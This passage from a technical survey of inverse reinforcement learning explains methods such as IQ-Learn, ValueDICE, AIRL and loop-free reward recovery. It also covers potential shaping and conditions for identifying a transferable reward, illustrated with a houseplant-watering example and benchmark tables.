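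That figure excludes the recorded data that Ren and colleagues used to train the model in advance. With 10,000 or 25,000 recorded transitions, parts of the maze had almost no coverage, so they used 80,000. They also borrowed the idea of working backwards for HyPER, starting its imagined rollouts near the end of the expert's trajectories and moving the starting points towards the beginning as training went on.

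FILTER failed even though Swamy and colleagues had reported record results for it on the same kind of maze. Ren and colleagues explain that the earlier experiments also mixed expert data into the policy's training. The 2023 baseline without expert starts used the same mixture, so the starts helped, but they weren't enough by themselves.

### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

The search is also shorter if the loop starts with a good policy and a good reward. Xu and colleagues get both from behavioral cloning. Their first reward is $\log\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloned policy. Suppose this policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at each step in the tree. The expert's action then has a reward of −0.01 and the other action −4.6, so the learner gets useful feedback from the first step instead of only at the leaf.

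Their method, CoPT-AIL, then continues with ordinary adversarial training. For $|S|$ states, $N$ demonstrations and $K$ rounds, Xu and colleagues bound its loss, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\frac{C|S||A|H^2}{KN}+\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|H^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|H^4}{KN}}.$$

The first term comes from the initial reward, the second from the limited number of demonstrations, and the third from the initial policy and its later updates. In the first and third terms, $K$ and $N$ appear only as a product, so doubling the number of demonstrations $N$ reduces both terms as much as doubling the number of rounds $K$. In the standard bound without pretraining, the terms that shrink with training depend only on $K$. Xu and colleagues conclude that their bound is better once $N$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C$.

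The constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of the clone's state frequency to the expert's. If the expert leaves the road once in a million trips and the clone once in a hundred, $C$ is at least 10,000. The guarantee is weakest when the clone drifts into places the expert almost never goes, which is the usual problem with cloning. Xu and colleagues argue that this drift affects the reward less than the policy, because the reward scores one action at a time and is accurate near the expert's states. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and assumes exact values for each policy, so, like the single-loop guarantee, it does not account for the exploration needed.

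Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks. It learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods, including FILTER and HyPE, on all eight tasks, and on four it came close to the expert's performance with much less interaction. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and more stable, with the largest improvements on two walking tasks. Each result comes from only three runs. The comparison leaves out HyPER, so it doesn't show whether a pretrained reward saves more interaction than a learned model.

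## Methods that avoid the alternation

HyPE and HyPER shorten the policy search, but they still run a search after every reward update. Other methods still aim to match the expert's visits, but they reformulate the problem to eliminate, or nearly eliminate, the separate reward and policy steps. Most learn a value function, because a soft-optimal agent's values determine both its policy and its reward.

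### One function for the reward and the policy

Soft value iteration computes values from a reward. Rearranging its equations gives the reward from the values:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Every table of $Q$-values therefore corresponds to exactly one reward and one policy. That policy is already soft-optimal for that reward, so there is no inner problem left to solve.

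In the two-morning plant example, skipping the first watering had $Q=1.97$. The next morning's soil is equally likely to be moist (value 1.47) or dry (value 0.47), which averages 0.97, so the implied reward is $1.97-0.97=1$, the reward we started from. A model-free method doesn't have this average. It uses one observed outcome at a time, so the implied reward is 0.50 if the soil stayed moist and 1.50 if it dried out.

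### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, substitute this identity into the maximum entropy game between a reward and a policy. Since each $Q$ already comes with its best policy, only one maximisation remains:

$$\max_Q\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,\phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]\Big)-\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term adds up the implied reward over the expert's visits. The function $\phi(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$ penalises large rewards, which makes the method minimise a chi-squared divergence. Other choices of $\phi$ give other divergences. The second term is the learner's expected return plus its entropy bonus, both already included in the value of the starting state. The objective is concave in $Q$ if $\phi$ is concave and non-decreasing. For the courier, without the penalty, the objective is $0.75\,Q_A+0.25\,Q_B-\log(e^{Q_A}+e^{Q_B})$,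 which is largest when $Q_A-Q_B=\log3\approx1.10$. Maximum entropy reached the same answer by alternating.

A network trained on so few starting states overfits their values. The flow equation offers a way around this, because for the visits of any policy, rescaled to add up to 1, the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the average starting value. IQ-Learn can therefore estimate the second term from a replay buffer or from the expert's own transitions. With the expert's transitions it needs no environment at all, and since $Q-V=\log\pi$, the problem becomes

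$$\min_Q\;-\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\frac1{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is behavioural cloning, so offline IQ-Learn is cloning with a penalty on the implied reward. The dynamics enter only through the penalty.

IQ-Learn needs sampled transitions but no dynamics model. It also needs no separate policy when there are only a few discrete actions. With continuous actions, summing $e^Q$ over every action is impossible, so Garg and colleagues use soft actor-critic to train a policy to be approximately proportional to $e^Q$. This brings back an alternation between updating the values and updating the policy, although both updates serve the same objective.

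With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn came within 8% of the expert's return on five simulated locomotion tasks. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL.

### LS-IQ and fixed rewards

For continuous control, Garg and colleagues penalised rewards on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's, which their derivation did not cover. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what this version does. Apart from the entropy term and with a standard scale, it minimises

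$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[(r_Q-1)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[(r_Q+1)^2\big],$$

where $r_Q$ is the implied reward. This resembles reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of 1 for everything the expert did and −1 for everything the learner did. Where their visits overlap, the best fit lies in between. For the courier and a learner that takes each route half the time, it is 0.2 on A and −0.33 on B.

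Because the rewards are fixed, their discounted sum with $\gamma=0.99$ always lies between −100 and 100, so LS-IQ clips its targets to that range. It also sets the target for the expert's pairs to 100 instead of estimating it from the next state. This shortcut changes the original problem slightly and has only an intuitive justification, but it improved results significantly. Two extra corrections with a better theoretical basis made little difference.

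LS-IQ also corrects how IQ-Learn handles episodes that end early. IQ-Learn assigns a finished episode a value of zero, while LS-IQ assigns 100 if the expert finished it and −100 if the learner did. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, but the corrected version did.

When the demonstrations lack actions, LS-IQ trains an inverse dynamics model to predict the action from two consecutive states. This model doesn't predict next states, so the method is still model-free in the sense used here. On simulated walkers, LS-IQ performed about as well without the demonstrators' actions as with them.

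### ValueDICE: matching visits without the learner's rollouts

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used a similar substitution in their method ValueDICE. They start from the reverse KL divergence, which in terms of reward is

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)=\min_r\;\log\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[e^{-r(s,a)}\big]+\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big].$$

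The second average normally requires rollouts of the current policy. If we write $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[Q(s',a')]$, with the next action $a'$ drawn from the policy, the later terms cancel and leave only the value at the start:

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;\log\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\Big[e^{-(Q(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb E[Q(s',a')])}\Big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

ValueDICE's objective requires the expert's transitions and some starting states, but no dynamics model or learner rollouts. A policy gradient on this objective replaces the inner problem. But the two-player game between $Q$ and the policy remains, and in practice ValueDICE alternates small steps on each.

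With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat discriminator-actor-critic on every simulated task except Walker. Without any practice in the environment, it also outperformed behavioral cloning. With ten demonstrations, cloning reached the expert's level too.

The exponential and the logarithm both contain averages, so estimating them from a small batch, or from a single next state, gives a biased gradient. Kostrikov and colleagues found the bias harmless on their benchmarks. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, list it among several flaws. Another is that the substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from different reinforcement learning algorithms. The results depended on which algorithm had produced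 the demonstrations, and ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

### Replacing the reward update with a subtraction

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returns to the older goal of matching feature expectations. Its method learns successor features $\psi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of features after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A network can learn them from single transitions, much as it would learn a value function.

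Like Abbeel and Ng's projection method, successor feature matching gets the reward weights by subtraction. It uses $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$, the difference between the expert's and the policy's feature expectations, so it has no discriminator to train. The value of an action under this reward is $\psi(s,a)^\top(\mu_E-\mu(\pi))$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is the policy's successor feature vector, so the policy can improve immediately without a separate value network. Each time the reward changes, the method takes one policy gradient step instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

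The method doesn't need a dynamics model, but the learner still has to interact with the environment. The method learns its features, so a designer doesn't have to specify them. Because these features depend only on states, it doesn't need the expert's actions either. On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, its average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. As with GAIL, the reward stops being informative once the learner matches the expert.

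### An older shortcut from economics

Economists ran into the same computational problem when inferring preferences from choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy is equivalent to John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, an econometric method from the 1980s. Both recompute the soft-optimal values after every reward update.

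In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed a way to avoid this, the conditional choice probability method. It first estimates the expert's policy $\hat\pi_E$, for example by counting choices in each state. It then uses the values of following that policy in place of the optimal values:

$$\hat Q_w(s,a)=r_w(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\hat\rho(s',a'\mid s,a)\,\big[r_w(s',a')-\log\hat\pi_E(a'\mid s')\big].$$

$\hat\rho(s',a'\mid s,a)$ is the expected number of later visits to $(s',a')$ after taking $a$ in $s$. These counts don't depend on the reward, so the method computes them once. Each reward update then requires a matrix multiplication instead of solving a planning problem.

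Suppose the plant's owner waters 38% of the time on the second morning. If moist soil adds $m$ to the reward and watering subtracts $c$, the value of moist soil that morning is $m-0.38c+0.66$, where 0.66 is the entropy of the owner's choice. With the true $m=1$ and $c=0.5$, this equals 1.47, the optimal soft value. The shortcut is exact at the true reward if the expert is soft-optimal and the policy estimate is perfect. To reduce the effect of a poor estimate, a later method replaces $\hat\pi_E$ with the fitted policy and repeats the procedure, usually fewer than ten times.

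Both versions are model-based, because the visit counts require known or estimated transitions. On a 64-by-64 grid, maximum causal entropy took 10,699 seconds, the repeated version took 341 seconds, and the single version took 104 seconds. Across all tests, the single version was 13 to 103 times faster than maximum causal entropy.

The drawback is that the expert's policy can be harder to estimate than the expert's feature expectations. A few trajectories can show that an expert avoids obstacles without showing what the expert does in each cell. In a test of this kind with little data, maximum causal entropy did well and the faster methods did poorly. With more data, they all performed about equally.

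### Loop-free inverse reinforcement learning

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the expert's policy first, but for continuous actions, where counting is impossible. It uses a diffusion policy, which is a network that generates an action by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To remove the noise, the network has to learn the score, $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is the direction in which a small change makes an action more typical of the expert.

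For a soft-optimal expert, the score also describes the value function. Let $\mu$ be a reference policy, such as uniformly random actions, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the bonus for staying close to it. Then

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=\log\mu(a\mid s)+\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\varepsilon},\qquad \nabla_aQ=\varepsilon\,\big(\nabla_a\log\pi_E-\nabla_a\log\mu\big).$$

$V(s)$ drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the action. If a driver's steering angle follows a bell curve with mean 2° and standard deviation 1°, the score at angle $a$ is $-(a-2)$. With a uniform reference and $\varepsilon=1$, the action-value function must be $-(a-2)^2/2$ plus a term that depends only on the state.

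The method has three stages and trains each network in turn on the frozen outputs of the earlier ones.

**Values.** The method trains a network $\hat Q$ so that its gradient matches the one given by the score at expert actions with a little noise added. An extra term pushes $\hat Q$ to be at least a fixed margin higher at the expert's action than at nearby alternatives. A second network $\hat V$ is then trained to minimise the average of $e^z-z-1$ over actions from the reference policy, where $z=(\hat Q-\hat V)/\varepsilon$. At the minimum, $e^z$ averages 1, and rearranging that condition gives the soft value, so the method doesn't need to integrate over all actions.

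**Offset.** Adding any function $b(s)$ to $\hat Q$ leaves its gradient unchanged, so the first stage can't determine how good each state is overall. A third network learns $b(s)$ by minimising

$$\Big[\hat Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\big(\hat V(s')+b(s')\big)\Big]^2,$$

which is the squared implied reward, plus a small penalty on $b$ itself. The method also pushes the values of states that end an episode towards zero, and refits $\hat V$ afterwards. This rule selects small rewards that fit the data. It is a convention, since every other $b$ explains the expert's actions equally well, but leaving out the offset made results worse in all the tasks tested.

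To estimate the reward, the method uses the calibrated values to compute $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ for every recorded transition. It then clips and rescales the results and trains a final network $r(s,a)$ to predict them.

The procedure uses no dynamics model and no practice in the environment, but in addition to the demonstrations it needs a fixed dataset collected with the reference policy. Chen and colleagues tested it on three mazes, a kitchen task for a robot arm, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared it with eight methods, including AIRL, maximum likelihood with and without a fixed dataset, CLARE, and two adversarial methods that use diffusion models (DRAIL and DIFO). The table gives training times in hours, including training the diffusion policy.

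| Task | Loop-free | Fastest other method | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 (AIRL) | 4.66 | 6.88 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 4.87 | 10.10 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 5.17 | 10.88 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 5.91 | 13.72 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 (AIRL) | 5.30 | 8.55 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 (CLARE) | 4.71 | 14.88 |

The speed-up over the fastest alternative ranges from 1.7 to 3.2 times, which Chen and colleagues round to 2–3 times. The measured run times cover only learning the reward. Optimising a policy for that reward still requires running reinforcement learning once, as Chen and colleagues did to test the rewards for the mazes and the kitchen.

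Besides being fast, the method learned the reward that best matched the true one, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Policies trained on this reward succeeded 98% of the time in the small maze, but only 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one, even with 2,000 demonstrations for each. The method is also sensitive to the margin in the first stage. Halving or doubling it cut success in the small maze from 98% to about 60%. The margin would be hard to choose in practice, where there is no true reward to check against.

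### When the value function absorbs the dynamics

A value function depends on both the reward, which describes what the expert wants, and the dynamics, which determine what happens after each action. Ren and colleagues object that methods based on values may therefore fail when the demonstrators had different dynamics, as with cars that have different wheel friction.

Suppose two plant owners have the same reward, but moist soil left unwatered dries out with probability 0.5 in one house and 0.9 in the other. On the first of the two mornings, a soft-optimal owner waters 50% of the time in the first house and 60% in the second. If the data don't record the house, a single $Q$-function fitted to both owners predicts about 55%, which is wrong for both. A method that infers the shared reward can plan separately for each house and reproduce both rates.

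Random transitions cause a different problem, because the identity between rewards and values then holds only on average over next states. In the original plant example, the two possible mornings implied rewards of 0.50 and 1.50. Their average is correct, but the average of their squares is 1.25 instead of 1. A penalty on squared rewards computed from single next states therefore also penalises differences between the values of possible next states, and training can reduce the penalty by giving good and bad outcomes similar values.

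The experimental evidence concerns noise. Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on walking tasks with random actions. IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on some of these tasks and trained unstably on others, and they suspect that it struggled to represent the randomness implicitly. However, Al-Hafez and colleagues saw one version of IQ-Learn do badly on Hopper and Walker without such noise, and they suspect the cause was how it treats episodes that end early. The noise may therefore explain only part of the failure. For different dynamics, Ren and colleagues ran no experiment and argue from principle and from the past results of reward-based methods.

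Garg and colleagues concede that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer. They offer a variant whose rewards depend only on the state, but Al-Hafez and colleagues found that it performed poorly on standard benchmarks. Garg and colleagues also suggest fitting an explicit reward to the learned values, as the last stage of the loop-free method does. This fit averages over next states, which removes much of the noise from the final reward.

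It can even help with the two houses. If the shared value of watering stays at 1.97, the shared value of skipping is about 1.77. The implied reward for skipping is then 0.80 in the first house and 1.20 in the second, so a network trained on equal amounts of data from both would learn the correct value of 1. In longer tasks, the next state's value would also be a compromise, and the errors might not cancel. Chen and colleagues did not test noisy transitions or demonstrators with different dynamics.

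### Text generation

A language model writes by appending one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is simply the longer text. This transition is known, deterministic and the same for every writer, so neither form of the objection applies. The average over next states disappears, and the implied reward of a token is

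$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s+a),$$

where $s+a$ is the text with the token added. The vocabulary is finite, so $V$ is an ordinary sum, and the scores that a language model already computes for each possible token can serve as $Q$.

Standard training on human text is behavioural cloning, and offline IQ-Learn adds only a penalty on the implied rewards. The penalty matters because adding the same constant to every token's score changes the implied rewards but not the generated text. This is the same ambiguity as the offset $b(s)$ in the loop-free method. With deterministic transitions, maximising likelihood and solving the min-max game give the same result, so the choice of objective matters less.

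Ren and colleagues themselves name language modelling as a problem where value-based methods can perform well, citing Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch (2023). That method adds backtracking, which lets the model undo a token, and the effect of undoing a token is as predictable as that of appending one. Some work on language still alternates between a discriminator and a policy, including the 2025 work on learning rewards for reasoning.

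The advantage also depends on what counts as a transition. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, which is random and varies between users. A value function trained on many conversations would then reflect the users' habits as well as the expert's preferences.

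## Whether matched visits recover the expert's reward

A learner that matches the expert's visits earns the expert's return, so it doesn't need to know the reward as long as the environment stays the same. The reward matters when the dynamics change. For example, reaching the same goals on ice takes different driving actions, which a policy copied on dry asphalt doesn't include. With the right reward, the learner could train again on ice.

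A method can therefore imitate the expert perfectly and still learn a reward that fails elsewhere. GAIL's discriminator gives no signal once the visits match, and a new policy trained on guided cost learning's pouring reward got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. Better training would not fully solve the problem, because some of the many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour stop working when the dynamics change.

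### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of changes to a reward that never change the best policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on their result. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and set

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each step adds the potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it with the same discount. All the potential terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, so every policy that starts in $s_0$ has its return shifted by the same amount. Apart from rescaling, these potential-based changes are the only ones that preserve the best policy whatever the dynamics.

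With a discount of 0.5, the original houseplant example has a reward of 1 for moist soil and a penalty of 0.5 for watering. Moist soil left unwatered is equally likely to be moist or dry the next morning, so if moist soil has a potential of 3 and dry soil has a potential of 0, the average next potential is 1.5. The reward for skipping watering when the soil is moist then becomes $1+0.5\times1.5-3=-1.25$.

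| | Moist, skip | Moist, water | Dry, skip | Dry, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shaped reward | −1.25 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Shaping the reward lowers all three owners' returns by exactly 3. The careful owner's goes from 1.4 to −1.6, the forgetful owner's from 1.375 to −1.625, and the contrary owner's from 1.2 to −1.8. The ranking is therefore the same, even though the shaped reward seems to describe someone who dislikes moist soil and enjoys watering.

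### How a reward can contain the old dynamics

The shaped reward in the table depends only on the state and the action, so its values incorporate the old transition probabilities. In the old pot, watering moist soil raised the chance of moist soil the next morning from 0.5 to 1. The shaping turns this increase into a bonus of $0.5\times0.5\times3=0.75$, which exceeds the effort of 0.5.

If the plant moves to a self-watering pot, moist soil always stays moist. The best policy is then never to water, which earns a true return of 2. The shaped reward is still −1 for watering and −1.25 for skipping, and the soil stays moist either way, so a learner trained on this reward waters every morning and earns a true return of only 1.

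The error comes from averaging over the old next states. If we compute the shaped reward from the next state that actually occurs, skipping in the new pot earns $1+1.5-3=-0.5$ and watering earns −1, so the learner correctly skips. Fu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one action leads to a loop with positive reward and another to a loop with negative reward. A shaped reward can reward the agent for choosing the first action instead of for completing the good loop. If the two actions then swap their effects, the learner repeats the bad loop forever.

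### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to separate the reward from the shaping. It builds on the GAN version of guided cost learning, but its discriminator judges single transitions instead of whole trajectories:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The network $g$ estimates the reward from the current state alone, so it cannot encode where an action led under the original dynamics. The network $h$ models the shaping. As in the GAN version, the policy maximises the estimated reward, here $f$, plus an entropy bonus. After training, we keep $g$ and discard $h$.

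When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so $f=\log\pi_E$. If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward $r(s)$ and transitions are deterministic, the soft value equations give

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

This has the same form as $f$, so $g=r$ and $h=V$ is a solution. To rule out other solutions, Fu and colleagues add a condition on the dynamics. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and require chains of links to connect all states. Since $g$ doesn't depend on the next state, $h$ and $V$ must differ by the same amount at every state the agent could reach next from a given state. Because chains of links connect all states, this difference is the same everywhere, so $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

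A robot that always works by day and charges by night breaks the condition, because no state leads to both a day state and a night state. If we add $c$ to the reward of every day state and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every night state, the changes cancel, so we can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether its reward is higher by day or by night.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, where it recovered the true reward. After they replaced the transition probabilities, a policy trained on that reward was still optimal. When $g$ also received the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random.

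In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn the robot around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for GAIL's original policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. In a maze whose wall moved after training, the state-only version of AIRL was the one method that reached the goal consistently. The discriminator was trained on rollouts from the previous 20 rounds so that the reward wouldn't fit only the latest policy.

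Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. When the dynamics did not change, AIRL scored 892 on HalfCheetah with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that used actions.

### Objections to AIRL's conditions

The guarantee requires deterministic transitions because $f$ depends on the next state and $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ does not. If moist soil may stay moist or dry out after the same action, $f$ must take the same value in both cases, so $h$ must be equal for moist and dry soil and can't represent the value function. Fu and colleagues suggest treating $f$ as a noisy estimate in random environments, but their recovery theorem doesn't cover them.

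*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the condition on links is too weak in random environments. Suppose an agent has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that the condition is correct if transitions are deterministic or if each state has enough actions with different effects, meaning as many linearly independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

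*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different condition, that $\mathbf P-I$ has rank $|S|-1$, where $\mathbf P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition to defend AIRL against later studies that reported poor transfer. They prove that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy it, and they blame the poor results on noisy reinforcement learning. They report much better transfer when they learn the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh rollouts, then train the new policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses old ones.

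The rank condition can't guarantee recovery, though the practical advice may be sound. With one day state and one night state, the matrix $\mathbf P-I$ has rank 1, which satisfies the condition, but the robot's reward is still ambiguous. Random matrices are also a poor model of a robot because it can move only to nearby states.

### What one expert reveals

Cao and colleagues also work out exactly what we can learn from a soft-optimal expert when we know the policy and the dynamics perfectly. For *any* function $v(s)$, the reward

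$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains the expert's policy and has $v$ as its soft value function. No other rewards explain it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward contains $nk$ numbers and the policy determines $n(k-1)$ of them, so $n$ remain free. All the remaining rewards are shaped versions of each other. The plant's reward has four numbers, and its owner's policy determines two.

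Assumptions about the form of the reward can supply the missing information. With the original reward and a discount of 0.5, a soft-optimal owner waters moist soil 44.7% of the time and dry soil 51.9% of the time. The log-odds of watering are −0.213 and 0.074. Suppose we assume that each watering costs the same amount $c$ in either state, and let $x$ be the discounted value of having moist instead of dry soil tomorrow. Watering raises the chance of moist soil by one half if the soil is moist and by 1 if it is dry, so

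$$\tfrac12x-c=-0.213,\qquad x-c=0.074.$$

These give $c=0.5$, the true cost. If the owner had always acted optimally, we could have inferred only that the cost lies between 1/4 and 2/3 (with the reward for moist soil fixed at 1), so the owner's occasional mistakes help identify the cost.

The same equations can be used to test AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If $c=0$, the log-odds for dry soil must be exactly twice those for moist soil. Here they have opposite signs, so no state-only reward can explain this owner's behavior. Cao and colleagues give the general form of this test.

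### Watching experts in different environments

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity without assumptions about the form of the reward. In the old pot, the true reward and the shaped reward from the first table lead to the same behaviour. In the self-watering pot, moist soil stays moist whatever the owner does, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. An owner with the true reward waters moist soil 38% of the time there, while one with the shaped reward would water it 56% of the time.

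Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two soft-optimal experts determine their shared reward up to a constant if the experts' dynamics or discounts differ suitably. Different discounts help because a more patient expert gives future rewards more weight. A deadline can provide similar information, since the same expert plans further ahead at the start of a task than at the end.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same setting and gives a rank test for two sets of dynamics. For a common discount, the condition is

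$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\;E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2|S|-1,$$

where $E$ copies each state's value to all its actions and $P^0$ and $P^1$ average values over next states. The columns of each half span the shaping changes that are invisible in that environment. At this rank, the only change invisible in both is adding a constant.

But passing this test is not enough when the data are finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a two-state example in which the true reward favours state 1. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a tiny effect in the other, and the rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. Yet the opposite reward, which penalises state 1, explains the expert's behaviour in both environments almost perfectly, because the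 expert has so little influence over its next state. If this opposite reward is learned and then used where the agent can choose to leave state 1, the soft value equations with a discount of 0.9 give a 64% chance of leaving, compared with 34% under the true reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment leaves a set of rewards that it can't distinguish, like a line on a plane, and sampling error widens each line into a band. If the lines cross at a large angle, the bands overlap in a small region. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and contains very different rewards. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most either expert loses under the learned reward, compared with the best policy for it. In any new environment, the policy trained on that reward then loses at most

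$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under the true reward, where $\theta$ is the angle and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound also grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it explains what matters better than it predicts actual losses. A second result shows that a reward from just one expert transfers approximately to similar dynamics.

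A test of the theory used a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better both with a south wind and when the actions swapped effects.

### Learning the dynamics to learn the reward

The formulas above assume that we know the transition probabilities. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where we don't. Suppose an adviser recommends a path to a carrot over a path to a treasure. The adviser may prefer carrots, or may prefer treasure but know that its path is nearly impassable. We can settle the question by exploring the treasure path, but not by collecting more recommendations at the same junction.

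They work with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. For an ordinary optimal expert and a finite horizon, a reward belongs to the set if we can write it as

$$r_t(s,a)=V_t(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')-A_t(s,a),$$

where $A_t$ is zero for the expert's actions and at least zero for all others. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the sum.) Because $P$ appears in this formula, an error in the dynamics becomes an error in the reward, multiplied by the values of later states. With 20 steps left, rewards of at most 1 and estimated probabilities that are off by 0.02 in total, the reward can be wrong by $20\times0.02=0.4$.

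Their algorithm, AceIRL, explores to reduce this error. It keeps confidence intervals for the reward that narrow as it revisits a state and action. In each round, it plans a policy to explore where uncertainty could still affect which policy is best, then records the transitions and the expert's recommended actions there. Like DAgger, it therefore needs an expert who stays available. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as a method that can query any state directly, on the order of $H^5|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ for rewards of at most 1. In simulations, it did significantly better than simpler exploration strategies.

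### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect, the learner can choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner who can design any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ of them to identify a reward on $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$. But a laboratory can usually make only a limited set of changes, such as switching between a few object weights or floor surfaces.

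Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case for linear rewards. They measure how informative an environment is by how much its soft-optimal policy changes when the reward weights change. Their algorithm first uses every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that is most informative about the weights that are still most uncertain.

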